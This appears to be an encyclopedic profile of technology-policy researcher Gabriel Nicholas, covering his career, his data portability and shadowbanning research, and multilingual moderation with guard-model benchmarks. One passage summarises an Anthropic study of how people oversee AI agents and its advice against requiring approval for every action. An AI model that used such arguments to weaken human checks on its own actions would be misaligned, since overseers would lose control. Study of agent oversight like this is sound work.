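# Gabriel Nicholas: career and research in technology policy

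## Career: software engineering, NYU, CDT, the US government and Anthropic

Gabriel Nicholas is a software engineer who became a technology-policy researcher. His published work covers whether competition improves when users can move their data between online services, how well software can police social media posts, and how people outside a company can study the data it holds. He did most of this work at New York University (NYU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit policy organisation in Washington. He then worked at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and by November 2025 he was on the policy staff of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models.

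The public evidence for his career consists mostly of short biographies from employers, publishers and event organisers, few of them dated. Only The Org's *Gabriel Nicholas*, a profile on a website that collects organisation charts, gives months for several of the jobs. It is a weak source because its heading lists him at CDT, its opening sentence says he is currently at the NTIA, and it has no entry for Anthropic. An institution's own page is more reliable where it has the same information.

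### Engineering and the Berkeley degree

Nicholas began his career in industry, working for five years as a software engineer at Yahoo, the web portal and search company, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Gabriel Nicholas*, an undated biography from his time as a fellow there. The Org also lists him as a mobile app developer at Flickr, a photo-sharing service, which no other biography mentions. Yahoo owned Flickr from 2005 to 2018, so his work on Flickr's apps may have been part of his five years at Yahoo, but this is a guess, and neither source dates the work.

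His master's degree is better documented. The Center for Cybersecurity, The Org and an undated speaker biography, *Gabriel Nicholas*, all list it as Information Management and Systems at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information, where students learn computing alongside the social and legal side of information systems. None gives a year. Only The Org lists his first degree, a Bachelor of Science in cognitive and brain science from Tufts University. If that is right, the speaker biography's description of him as "a software engineer by training" probably refers more to his years in industry than to his undergraduate study.

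### NYU

The NYU titles are easy to confuse, because Nicholas had ties to three of the university's research centres through two fellowships.

Nicholas held a joint research fellowship at NYU's Information Law Institute and Center for Cybersecurity, according to the speaker biography and his contributor page at Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy. The institute is part of the law school, and its people work on the law of privacy and data. Ira Rubinstein, a senior fellow there according to NYU School of Law, studies internet privacy, surveillance, big data and security, and joined CDT's board of directors in 2010. The Center for Cybersecurity brings together NYU researchers from engineering, law and other fields to study computer security. Its biography of Nicholas lists him only as a fellow, researching socioeconomic issues in cybersecurity.

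His other fellowship was at the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy, also at the law school. The center brings together lawyers, technologists, economists and others to study what drives innovation and which laws support it. Its *Our People* page lists him among its alumni as "Fellow 2019-21". This is the best-dated entry in his career, since the institution itself gives both a start and an end. On 8 April 2021, the center published his white paper *Interoperability and Portability in the Wild*, about the technical barriers users face when they transfer data between services. It is one of several pieces he wrote on data portability, a user's ability to take their data out of one online service and use it in another.

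The end date of the joint fellowship is less certain. The Org lists his posts at the Information Law Institute and the Center for Cybersecurity as running from July 2019 to August 2024. But the speaker biography places the joint fellowship before his move to CDT, which The Org dates to July 2021, and while he was at CDT, Tech Policy Press described him as "formerly" a joint fellow. He may have kept a nominal affiliation until August 2024, the month before his government job began, according to The Org, but the biographies don't confirm this. His working fellowship at NYU probably ran from 2019 to about 2021, which matches the Engelberg dates.

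### CDT

CDT works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Job titles on its staff page indicate teams for free expression, privacy and data, security and surveillance, elections and AI governance, and a European branch. The Org is the only source for Nicholas's start date of July 2021, though the month fits with the end of his Engelberg fellowship. Most biographies from these years call him a research fellow, but The Org gives the longer title "Senior Policy Analyst and Resident Research Fellow".

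His subject there was AI and content moderation. Content moderation is the detection and handling, by people or software, of posts that break a platform's rules or the law. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so they leave much of the first sorting to software. The speaker biography describes his focus more specifically as AI explainability in content moderation systems. Explainability here means how far anyone can say why an automated system flagged or removed a particular post. Engineers can point to the line in a list of banned words that caught a post, but a system that learned from thousands of labelled examples may contain no such line, in which case neither the user nor the company can simply look up why the post was removed.

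Some of this software uses large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to analyse and generate language. The public knows them mainly as chatbots, but they can also sort posts. Nicholas's work at CDT included *Lost in Translation*, on how these models handle languages other than English, and *Grounding AI Policy*, on researchers' access to records of how people use AI systems.

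He held another fellowship in this period. According to Tech Policy Press, he was a Transatlantic Digital Debate Fellow with two think tanks, the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin and New America in Washington. The Org lists New America among his previous employers, presumably because of this fellowship.

### Writing for general readers

Nicholas has also written for newspapers and magazines since at least his time at NYU. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity lists *Wired*, *Slate* and the *LA Review of Books* as having published his work on social issues in technology. Biographies from his CDT years list *Wired*, *Slate* and *The Boston Globe*. The *Gabriel Nicholas* speaker biography says he writes about privacy and competition in tech, and it lists op-eds alongside articles in academic journals and law reviews, so he seems to have written about much the same questions for general and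 academic readers.

He also wrote for *Foreign Policy*. His author page there lists him as a research fellow at CDT, which suggests that he wrote for the magazine after leaving NYU.

### The US government

The NTIA advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. In *Building an NTIA to Meet This Historic Moment*, Davidson (2024), then its administrator, described its work as connecting everyone in America to the internet, managing the federal government's airwaves, and making policy for new technologies such as AI.

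According to The Org, Nicholas joined NTIA in September 2024 as a "Senior Policy Analyst". His Bluesky profile, as reproduced on a third-party website, gives his title as "Senior Policy Advisor at NTIA" (Nicholas, 2024). "Advisor" is more likely to be correct because the profile is written in his own name, although people do paraphrase their job titles on social media. The Org also lists him as a "Senior Policy Analyst" at CDT, so whoever compiled its profile may have copied the title from one entry to the other. His NTIA title rests on these two sources alone, but an NTIA staff page or announcement would settle it.

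Both sources list him at the NTIA and CDT at the same time. They may not be independent, since sites like The Org often draw on what people write about themselves. Neither explains how he divided his time between a government agency and an advocacy organisation, or what he worked on at the NTIA.

Nicholas's Bluesky feed from late 2024 mixes research and technology policy with jokes and magazine stories. On 1 December 2024 he recommended a new paper on how large language models learn to reason. The researchers had examined the text that models learn from and found evidence against the idea that a model answers reasoning questions by retrieving stored answers. They argued that models rely instead on procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to work through a kind of problem. Nicholas wrote that the paper complicated what it means for a model to "parrot" its training data, a reference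 to the familiar criticism that these systems only repeat what they have read.

### Anthropic and AI agents

The next dated evidence of his career is a podcast episode that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, released on 4 November 2025. In it, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law interviewed Nicholas about AI agents. The episode notes, Frazier and Nicholas (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, list him as a member of the Product Public Policy team at Anthropic. His Lawfare contributor page, *Gabriel Nicholas*, gives the same title and no other detail. He probably changed jobs between December 2024 and November 2025, but no biography gives a more precise date. Neither Lawfare text mentions CDT, NYU or the NTIA, so identifying the Anthropic employee as the former CDT fellow is an inference from the name and field, though a fairly safe one.

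Ashley Zlatinov leads the team. According to her biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the team brings policy considerations into the development and release of Anthropic's products and tries to deal early with the policy problems of increasingly autonomous systems. An interview about agents fits that job closely. Frazier and Nicholas define agents as AI tools that can complete tasks autonomously on a person's behalf. According to the episode description, agents are widely expected to be everywhere soon, and their use in sensitive tasks raises technical, social, economic and political questions. Nicholas goes through the questions that AI companies are considering and introduces "some solutions", which the description does not specify.

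Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* on 18 February 2026, with Miles McCain listed first among its twenty authors and Nicholas seventeenth. As of December 2026, it is his latest known signed work. The study does not specify each author's contribution, so although Nicholas put his name to its recommendations, he did not necessarily write them.

The researchers treat an agent as an AI system that uses tools, which lets them count tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes, such as editing a file. Some of their records came from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build Claude into their own products. These records covered thousands of deployments but showed only one action at a time, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. The rest came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These showed whole sessions,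 but from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Claude classified the actions by risk, autonomy and human involvement, and privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand.

The most important finding for policy is that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking permission more often than newcomers do, but also interrupt it more often. The researchers interpret this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. They acknowledge other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the newcomers' caution may come from the product's settings. Software is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can run the code to see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance,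 checking an agent's work may take considerable effort, and users might be slower to trust it.

The evidence from the public API is weaker. Human involvement appeared to fall as the agent's goal became more complex. The researchers treated 80% as an upper limit on the share of tool calls with direct human oversight, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But they could not see what customers did with the results, so a person may have later reviewed the work of an agent that looked unsupervised. Several of the groups of actions that Claude rated riskiest appeared to be security tests in which the danger was staged.

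On this basis Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring a human to approve every action an agent takes. The researchers expect such a rule to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". They would rather have regulators look at whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. This advice is convenient for Anthropic, which sells agents, and it rests mainly on how programmers use one of its products. The researchers also recommend that developers keep monitoring agents after release, consider training models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise it with the user, and give users a trustworthy view of what the agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it. They don't go beyond recommendations because, they say, the measurement of agents in real use has only just begun.

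## Research at NYU: does data portability help competition?

At NYU Nicholas worked mostly on data portability, which policymakers hoped would expose large technology companies to more competition. Someone who has used a social network for ten years has photos, conversations and contacts there, and gives up much of that by leaving. Economists call this loss a switching cost. It protects an established company even against a better product, because a rival has to make up for what users leave behind. Policymakers hoped that if people could take their data with them, more of them would try new services and more entrepreneurs would build them.

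By 2019 data portability had unusually broad support. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, already gave people a right to obtain their personal data in a form that software can read. US senators from both parties had introduced the ACCESS Act, a bill to make platforms with more than 100 million monthly American users open their data to competitors. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for portability rules. Portability also appealed to regulators as a milder remedy than breaking up companies.

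Facebook had let users download their data since 2010 and Google since 2011, but when Nicholas and Michael Weinberg, the executive director of the Engelberg Center, wrote *Data Portability and Platform Competition* (2019), they could not find a single competing product built on those downloads. To learn whether the data was useful to competitors, they showed it to people who might build competing products.

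### The Facebook export study

The study covered one-time downloads of a user's data. It left out API interoperability, an ongoing software connection between services, because the platform that runs the connection can restrict or withdraw it.

About 12 people from the Engelberg Center's contacts in the New York technology industry took part. They included developers, product managers, executives and people from venture capital, and their employers ranged from small start-ups to well-known companies. They met in small groups for about two hours, under a rule that kept their comments anonymous. Each group first discussed what data Facebook was likely to hold. It then looked at an export from one researcher's account, with the names changed, and tried to think of products to build with it. Nicholas and Weinberg set a low bar for competition, counting any product that could survive alongside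 Facebook, even if it drew no users away.

Facebook published no guide to the format of the files and did not supply one on request, so the researchers worked out the structure themselves. The export contained the pages the user had liked, friends' names and the date of each friendship, comments, group posts, events, searches and purchases. Much of it lacked context. A comment came with its text, its time and the name of the photo's owner, but without the photo, the replies or any identifying number. Even if the commenter and the photo's owner both uploaded their exports to the same new service, the service could not match the comment to the photo. For an event the user had attended, the file gave only a name, a start time and an end time, so a new service could not tell one Saturday-night birthday party from another.

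The participants cared most about the user's interests and friends, because a start-up needs to find its first users. But the export included contact details for only about 2% of the friends, too few to be useful for sending invitations. A service could match two friends who had both joined and uploaded their lists, but that helps only once it has many users, and by then it can map their friendships without Facebook's data. Participants saw little value in profile details such as a hometown, which users will retype for a service they like. Most of their product ideas resembled Facebook, including its targeted advertising, for which Facebook had far more data than a newcomer could collect from individual uploads.

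Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that regulators should not rely on portability as their main remedy against large social networks. They thought portability was more promising for data with a stable format and a clear owner, especially if the data's value does not depend on other people's private data. Bank transactions, playlists and fitness records fit this description better than comments do.

The study can't settle the question, because it relied on a dozen people from one center's network looking at one person's account. The researchers also removed all private messages from the export to protect privacy, so the participants never saw what may have been the most useful part. Nicholas later pointed out that Facebook's message files, unlike its comment files, include both sides of a conversation and could in theory help someone build a rival messaging service. Nobody seems to have built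 a competitor from these downloads in nine years, which is stronger evidence, though the lack of documentation may explain that just as well as the data itself does.

### Four barriers to entry

In *Taking It With You* (*Michigan Technology Law Review*), Nicholas (2021) explains the lack of competitors more generally. He argues that existing portability tools reduce switching costs, but that a new platform also has to overcome established platforms' unique access to data, economies of scale and network effects.

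Exports do make switching easier when people value the data for its own sake. A reader who has rated hundreds of books on Goodreads, a site owned by Amazon, will leave more readily if the ratings come along. The best precedent dates from November 2003, when US regulators began requiring mobile carriers to let customers keep their phone numbers when they switched, and small, medium and large phone plans all became cheaper. But a few big carriers dominated that market, whereas technology has a few giants and many small firms, so easier switching can help the giants. A small business may start with Pipedrive, a cheap program for managing customer relationships, and move to Salesforce, the industry standard, as it grows. The difficulty of moving delays that switch, and portability would make it happen sooner.

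Unique data access means that one company has data nobody else can get, such as the readings from its own internet-connected thermometers. Portability helps a little because patients can pass their readings to a health app, though the manufacturer still knows more about which readings to trust and may hold some back. The UK tried something similar with Midata, a scheme under which banks let customers download their transactions in a standard format. Nicholas found only one major company, GoCompare, that had built the price-comparison tool the government hoped for, and no official figures on whether more people had changed banks. Speed can also be a barrier. The ride-hailing company Lyft adjusts prices as orders build up in an area, and an export that takes hours or weeks to arrive is too slow for that, while an API can deliver data in a fraction of a second. Nicholas writes in his abstract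 that neither exports nor APIs address unique data access, which is a stronger claim than his own analysis supports.

Economies of scale arise because more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Data exports and APIs do little to change this, since the established platform usually keeps its copy of the data and the newcomer's product stays worse until many people have moved. LinkedIn did grow with ported data, by letting users upload their email contacts. Up to 7% of users did so, and invitations rose by more than 30%. LinkedIn also sent invitees repeated reminders without the inviter's explicit permission, and paid $13 million to settle a lawsuit over them.

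Network effects are the hardest barrier for a social network, which becomes more valuable as more people use it. Someone who moves to a new one alone finds nobody to talk to. Nicholas draws on the economist David Evans, whose strategies for launching a platform all involve bringing groups of people over together. Existing portability tools, however, move one person at a time.

A fuller export would be more useful to competitors, but much of the data they need belongs partly to other people. If Bob uploads a photo and tags Alice in it, the GDPR may let Bob export the photo but not let Alice do so, because Bob may later want to delete it. The more narrowly a platform defines each user's own data, the better it protects other users and the less a competitor can rebuild from an export. Facebook therefore had a legitimate privacy reason for offering an export that was of little use to its competitors.

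APIs provide fresher data, but the platform decides who may connect and what they receive. Facebook long barred apps that copied its core features. On the day Twitter launched its video app Vine, Zuckerberg personally approved cutting off its access to Facebook's API, which Vine used to help people find their friends. Zynga's case is less clear. The games company got 93% of its revenue through Facebook in 2011, and its valuation fell from $15 billion to $3 billion in six months around the time Facebook restricted game invitations, but many Facebook users hated them. A regulator would have to judge such cases while leaving the platform free to update its software.

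Companies may use even a well-policed API only to copy existing products. Nicholas points to a 1996 US law that gave long-distance phone companies access to local networks. Few customers switched, because the rival packages were almost identical. He thinks APIs work better for products that complement a platform. For example, the dating app Tinder used Facebook data to fill in people's profiles, and had a strong brand by the time Facebook released its own dating service.

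### Leaving as a group

Nicholas himself proposes collective portability, which would let users who share data move it to a new platform together and require the old platform to help them coordinate. In one of his hypothetical cases, five friends want to move a text thread from Apple's iMessage to WhatsApp because one of them is about to swap an iPhone for an Android phone. The group's membership is clear, and the shared data is the thread, including every message and image. iMessage would hold a vote inside the app and, with so few people, might require all five to agree. The friends would give iMessage their WhatsApp credentials, and iMessage would send the thread across. Some details would be lost, such as message reactions, which WhatsApp did not have at the time. The connection would end after the transfer, so WhatsApp would not depend on Apple's continued cooperation.

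This avoids the privacy problem because everyone whose words are in the thread has agreed to the move. The new service also gains several connected users at once. But five friends can already start a new WhatsApp group without help, so they would mainly gain their old messages from the proposal. Large groups have much more trouble coordinating, and the rules for them are much harder to write. In another of Nicholas's cases, a Facebook group with ten thousand members, somebody has to decide how many votes a move requires, how to count inactive members, and what happens to the posts of people who voted against it. If a majority can take those posts along, the conflict between privacy and competition returns.

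Nicholas accepts that collective portability would be complicated and that people may not use it if it is poorly designed. He expects dominant platforms to resist it, which would leave the design to regulators who may lack the technical knowledge. He also worries about groups that a platform has banned. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed a forum of 150,000 members for harassment. Some of them restarted it on Voat, a near-copy of Reddit, where it reached 18,700 members. With collective portability, more of them might have moved, and they could have taken the banned posts with them. No major platform offered group transfers when Nicholas wrote, so he could not show how many groups would use them.

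Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had already proposed a different remedy for much the same problem. His *Enhancing Competition with Data and Identity Portability* (2018) describes "identity portability", which would let people who leave a social network keep their verified identity and their permission to exchange messages with those who stay. One of the five friends could then move to WhatsApp alone and keep reading and answering the thread there, while the other four noticed no change. That friend would not have to persuade the others to move, which is an advantage when friends want different things from a service.

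The drawback is a permanent connection between competitors, with the same imbalance of power that Nicholas sees in APIs. The old platform might delay outsiders' messages or display them badly. Gans replies that this would also annoy the platform's own users, and that regulators could monitor the service and impose penalties. The choice between the two proposals depends largely on whether regulators can police a lasting connection more easily than a group can agree to move.

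Gans also cites phone numbers as a precedent, but stresses that regulators had also required phone networks to connect. A customer who changed carriers could still call everyone. The phone example is therefore weaker support for data exports from social networks, where people who leave usually lose touch with those who stay.

### Would portability rules favour incumbents?

Either remedy needs the cooperation of platforms that have little to gain from it. In *The New Portability*, a comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, Nicholas (2020) attributes this to a change in the market. When the programmer Brad Fitzpatrick popularised data portability in 2007, people were tired of re-entering their details on each new social network, and a company that let users leave with their data could expect to attract users from other networks. By 2020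 a few platforms had most of the users, so portability would mainly cause them to lose users.

Nicholas submitted his recommendations shortly before a September 2020 FTC workshop where regulators, companies, consumer advocates and academics discussed portability (Roschke and Zach, 2020, *Data to Go*). He asked the agency to make companies document their exports, include unique identifiers, send data directly to another service on request, and let groups move together. Documentation and identifiers would fix specific faults identified in the Facebook study, and he had found no documentation for the exports of any of the seven services he examined. He calls the technical problem "uncomplicated". That is plausible for identifiers, which platforms already keep internally, but hard to reconcile with his own account of how a large group would vote to leave.

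Thomas Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, expects portability rules to help the companies they target. He argues in *If Data Portability is the Solution, What's the Problem?* (Lenard, 2020) that setting technical standards is slow and expensive, and that the largest firms have the resources to shape them. He also doubts that switching costs matter much for most services, since people can use several social networks or search engines at once. He expects companies to invest less if rivals share the benefits, and would rather use antitrust law to address market power.

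Some of the best evidence on this dispute comes from a workshop that Nicholas ran in January 2021. *Interoperability and Portability in the Wild* (Nicholas, 2021) summarises the complaints of more than a dozen practitioners whose products depend on data that other companies hold. They worked in healthcare, finance, energy, agriculture, cars and medical devices. He left out social media, where most of the benefit to users comes from network effects.

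Their experience supports Lenard on standards. European carmakers had devised a standard that let them control who could use a car's data, and US electricity companies had shown little interest in updating one from 2012. Companies also put up technical obstacles. John Deere encrypted the data on its tractors' wiring, which kept out other firms' attachments. One developer estimated that it cost $800,000 to $1 million to make a single attachment work with a single type of tractor, and a remote software update could undo the work.

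But the participants disagreed with the argument, which Lenard also makes, that competition gives companies a reason to offer portability. Banks and carmakers have many competitors and still restricted access. Healthcare was a more hopeful example, because US law had backed a standards body that participants considered independent of the big software vendors. Those vendors could still implement its standards badly, however. The participants had a commercial interest in easier access, and Nicholas reports their views as their own, without weighing them against those of the companies holding the data.

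Lenard's point about standards seems strongest against collective portability, where the rules must cover voting and membership as well as file formats. Nicholas would treat small entrants differently from large incumbents, which saves start-ups some expense but does not stop incumbents from influencing the rules. An independent standards body would be a better safeguard. Lenard's point about investment applies more to Gans's plan, because after a one-time transfer the rival's users have no further access to the old platform.

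The EU's Digital Markets Act has since required continuous, real-time portability, which is technically very different from a bulk download, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *The complex problem space of data portability* (2023). This is closer to API interoperability than to collective portability. Real-time access solves the problem of stale data, but regulators still have to deal with the platform's control over the connection.

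### Explaining algorithmic decisions

While at NYU, Nicholas also wrote about algorithms. *Explaining Algorithmic Decisions* (Nicholas, 2020), an article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, begins with a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, when it was still a DVD rental service. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that could improve its film recommendations by 10%. One team reached 8.43% in the first year, but progress then stalled. The teams that finally passed 10% were alliances, one of them made up of 23 teams. Combining many models in this way often makes a system more accurate, but also makes it harder to explain why the system recommended a particular film.

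## Research at CDT: automated moderation and languages other than English

At CDT, Nicholas moved from studying algorithms that recommend films to studying systems that decide which posts people see. In 2022 CDT published his *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning*. Web forum moderators first used shadowbans against trolls and spammers, who carried on posting without knowing that nobody else could see their posts. People now use the word whenever a platform hides or demotes their posts without telling them.

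Nicholas interviewed about two dozen people who thought they had been shadowbanned or who worked with such people, as he recounts in his *Atlantic* essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*. CDT also ran a national survey, which found that nearly one in ten US social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them, according to *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, research director Thakur's announcement of the report. These users most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%), and they were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender.

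CDT's *Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022) measured how many people suspected that a platform was hiding their posts. One of the signs they could choose was a drop in likes and comments, which has many other causes. The survey also set a target of 300 people who thought they had been shadowbanned in the past year, which probably explains why *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* (Rekdal, 2022) gives a much higher share, 274 out of 1,205 respondents. CDT seems to have recruited extra people who felt shadowbanned, so "nearly one in ten" is the better estimate for the public.

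In CDT's survey, one in 25 American Twitter users believed they had been shadowbanned. Nicholas compares this with a French study of more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles, which found signs of shadowbanning on nearly one in 40. The figures are fairly close, but the French researchers could detect only some methods of hiding posts and counted affected accounts at a given moment.

Nicholas would let platforms keep shadowbanning, but only against people who are looking for weaknesses in their filters, and would have them publish the circumstances in which they use it. An extremist, for example, may post every misspelling of a slur to see which one gets past the filter, and notifying them of each removal would help them find it. He thinks admitting to the practice in general terms would do little harm, because anyone sophisticated enough to require shadowbanning probably knows about it already.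 Secrecy can also protect indefensible rules, because users cannot object to rules they have not seen. According to leaked documents, TikTok instructed its moderators until at least late 2019 to keep people with "ugly facial looks" out of its main feed.

In the survey, 81% of users accepted that shadowbanning is sometimes justified. Even if platforms published their shadowbanning policies, a user still couldn't tell from them whether a particular post had been hidden or was just unpopular. Nicholas expects many users to distrust the companies' disclosures, so he also wants outside researchers to have data on which posts and accounts platforms have hidden.

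### How one model can cover many languages

In May 2023, Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst at CDT, published *Lost in Translation*, a report on another weakness of moderation, its poor performance in languages other than English. The report reviews existing research, much of it from computational linguistics. Nicholas and Bhatia did not build a model or run experiments, and several of their examples are hypothetical.

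A language model learns by predicting missing words in a huge amount of text. As it learns, it builds a kind of map on which words and sentences that often appear together are close to one another. A developer can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. The map lets the model recognise hateful posts that share few words with the examples.

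Few languages have enough text for this. English accounts for about 64% of websites, though only 16% of the world's people speak it. Nicholas and Bhatia count six other languages as high-resource: Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish. A few dozen, including Hindi and Portuguese, have far less text. Swahili, Amharic and hundreds of other low-resource languages have very little, and much of that comes from Wikipedia and the Bible.

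Multilingual language models, which train on many languages at once, partly make up for this shortage by using one language to learn about another. Suppose a researcher is collecting Hindi tweets about the weather, and one tweet says that its writer put on a shawl in August. A model trained only on Hindi may miss the tweet because *shaal* (shawl) never appears near *thaand* (cold) in its training text. A multilingual model's training text may include *thaand* near "cold", *shaal* near "shawl", and "cold" near "shawl", which lets the model connect the two Hindi words through English. In some tasks, such a model outperforms one trained on a single language. Researchers disagree about whether it has learned general rules of language or only imitates its training text.

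This appealed to companies that had a separate system for each language and each kind of harmful post. Each system cost money to maintain, and many languages had too little text to support one. Platforms were also under pressure after failing to act on posts that incited violence in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Myanmar. By 2023 Meta said that its XLM-R model could detect harmful posts in 100 languages. Google offered Perspective, which scores comments for "toxicity", in 18 languages, and the dating app Bumble used a model to detect abusive messages in at least 15.

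### Reasons for doubt

English dominates the text these models learn from. Google's mBERT, one of the most studied models at the time, trained on 15.5 gigabytes of English and as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba, a West African language. A model also has a limited vocabulary of words and word fragments, drawn largely from what appears most often in its training text. It might include the rare English word "riposte" but lack *escritorio*, the common Spanish word for "desk". Each added language leaves less room in the model for the others, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The problem is smaller for languages that resemble a well-documented one. When Muller and colleagues tested mBERT on languages it had not trained on, it did best in Swiss German, less well in Estonian and worst in Uyghur. Nicholas and Bhatia worry that companies will sacrifice performance in languages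 whose speakers are poor or have little political power.

Developers often fill gaps in training data with machine translation, for example by translating English text into Basque. But *uso*, the Basque word for dove, can also be an emasculating insult. If the word appears in a model's training data only in text translated from English, the model will associate it with peace and may overlook it in a call for violence. Collecting text from the web doesn't solve this, because much of the web text in smaller languages is itself machine-translated.

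A model may also miss a phrase's local meaning. Suppose a developer wants to detect anti-Muslim posts in Assamese, which has about 15 million speakers, mostly in northeast India. The model was trained on little Assamese text, so it relies on connections with Bengali and other languages. In most of those languages, "Bangladeshi Muslim" neutrally describes a person's nationality and religion. In Assam, people use it to cast local Muslims as foreigners, and the Indian government's efforts to repatriate people make the phrase more threatening. The model has learned the neutral meaning, so it leaves the post up.

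Banning the phrase would not fix the problem, because it would also block news reports about Muslims who really are from Bangladesh. The model needs examples labelled by Assamese speakers who know the region's politics, but companies had hoped to avoid that work by having models learn from other languages. The detector is hypothetical, but Nicholas and Bhatia take the phrase from a 2019 report by the campaign group Avaaz on Facebook posts in Assam.

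Few tests would reveal such a mistake. Developers usually translate tests from English, as OpenAI did to test GPT-4 in 26 languages, and translated tests leave out local insults. Hiring local people to write better tests is expensive, and for political posts it can be very difficult. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, a company would need people who know several languages and understand the ethnic conflicts but have no bias in them.

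Even when someone finds a mistake, its cause may be hard to trace. Perspective's researchers found that one of their models flagged tweets containing *sfiga*, Italian for bad luck, as hate speech. Only three training examples contained those letters, and two were labeled hate speech, apparently because *sfigati* is an insult meaning losers. In a multilingual model, the same error might spread to the Turkish word for unlucky, and an engineer checking only the Turkish examples would find nothing wrong with them.

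The evidence for these doubts is uneven. Researchers had measured large differences between languages, and Lin and colleagues had found that multilingual models detected hate speech no better than random guessing in some languages. The Basque, Assamese and Turkish examples show how a model could fail, but not how often one does. Nicholas and Bhatia also write that multilingual models "cannot" work equally well in all languages. The curse of multilinguality supports a weaker claim, that adding languages to a model of a given size leaves less capacity for each, and developers can add capacity by building bigger models.

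### What they recommend

Nicholas and Bhatia want companies to disclose where and how they use language models and which languages the models were trained on. Meta had recently trained a translation model on more than 200 languages, and Google had announced a plan to reach 1,000, but it was unclear what either meant by a model "working" in a language. Nicholas and Bhatia would rather see them improve quality in each language with help from local experts. They also want companies to give models narrow tasks and let users appeal to a human reviewer who knows the language. Companies are likely to resist this because it would bring back much of the expense they hoped to avoid by using a single model.

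Nicholas and Bhatia argue that researchers should study how these systems affect the people who speak each language, and develop better ways to find out why a model made a mistake. They say governments should never rely solely on these models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about immigration or social services. Governments should also not require platforms to moderate automatically, whether directly or by setting deadlines that only software can meet. Platforms would then remove too much, because the software may not distinguish a slur from a journalist's report of one. Nicholas and Bhatia propose no minimum standard for when a model is good enough to use in a language, and leave that to international discussions.

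In September 2023, Nicholas and Bhatia published a follow-up article, *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. The article explains why companies have not produced the missing data themselves. Once a good collection of Amharic text is on the web, every company can train on it, so the one that paid for it gains no advantage over its rivals. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Academics also have little reason to produce the data, because work on small languages is harder to publish in prestigious venues. Of 5,290 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published between May 2022 and January 2023, 311 named English in the abstract and 27 named German, the next most common language. Another 4,720 named no language, which almost always means they studied English.

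In the article, Nicholas and Bhatia propose that governments, foundations and the research-funding arms of technology companies pay local research groups, such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The closest precedent was LORELEI, a $26 million programme that the US military's research agency ran from 2015 to 2020 to build translation software for humanitarian emergencies. It produced many useful datasets, but the money went to large American universities and defence contractors. The agency also wanted software that could adapt quickly to any new language, but Nicholas and Bhatia think moderation needs deeper knowledge of each language.

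They prefer the model of EVALITA, an Italian event where researchers submit datasets for tasks such as identifying misogyny, and others compete to build the best system. Google has used some of the data to evaluate and improve its Italian moderation, which shows that a company will use good data that someone else has paid for. The example is weaker evidence that the model would work for low-resource languages, because Italy already has a national association of computational linguists to organise the competition.

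### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Much of the evidence in 2023 came from tests of XLM-R and mBERT, models that date from around 2019. Many newer tests examine guard models, which check the requests people send to a chatbot, and often its answers, for harmful content. Researchers usually report an F1 score, with a maximum of 1, that combines the share of harmful messages a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

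Some performance gaps between languages have become small. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.879 on users' requests in ten Indic languages, against 0.891 in English. The guard model in *CREST* (2025) scored nearly as well on low-resource languages outside its training data as on those in it. These are the developers' own evaluations, but they show that training a model in one language can now help it a great deal in another. They also make near-equal performance look more achievable than Nicholas and Bhatia thought, at least for some groups of languages.

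African languages remain further behind. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on chatbot conversations in ten African languages, based on questions from local experts such as doctors and teachers. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.97 when both the conversation and the safety rules were in English, 0.85 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 0.78 when both were. Some of this drop may come from the translations, which the researchers produced with Google Translate. They filtered out poor translations and had to exclude one language, Tumbuka, entirely.

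*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports the test closest to social media moderation. It compares five open systems in eleven languages, using short statements that native speakers wrote or checked. The score measures how well a system ranks hateful statements without slurs or swearing above harmless ones that resemble hate speech, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives results for three guard models in five of the languages, with the average accuracy of individual native speakers for comparison.

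| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

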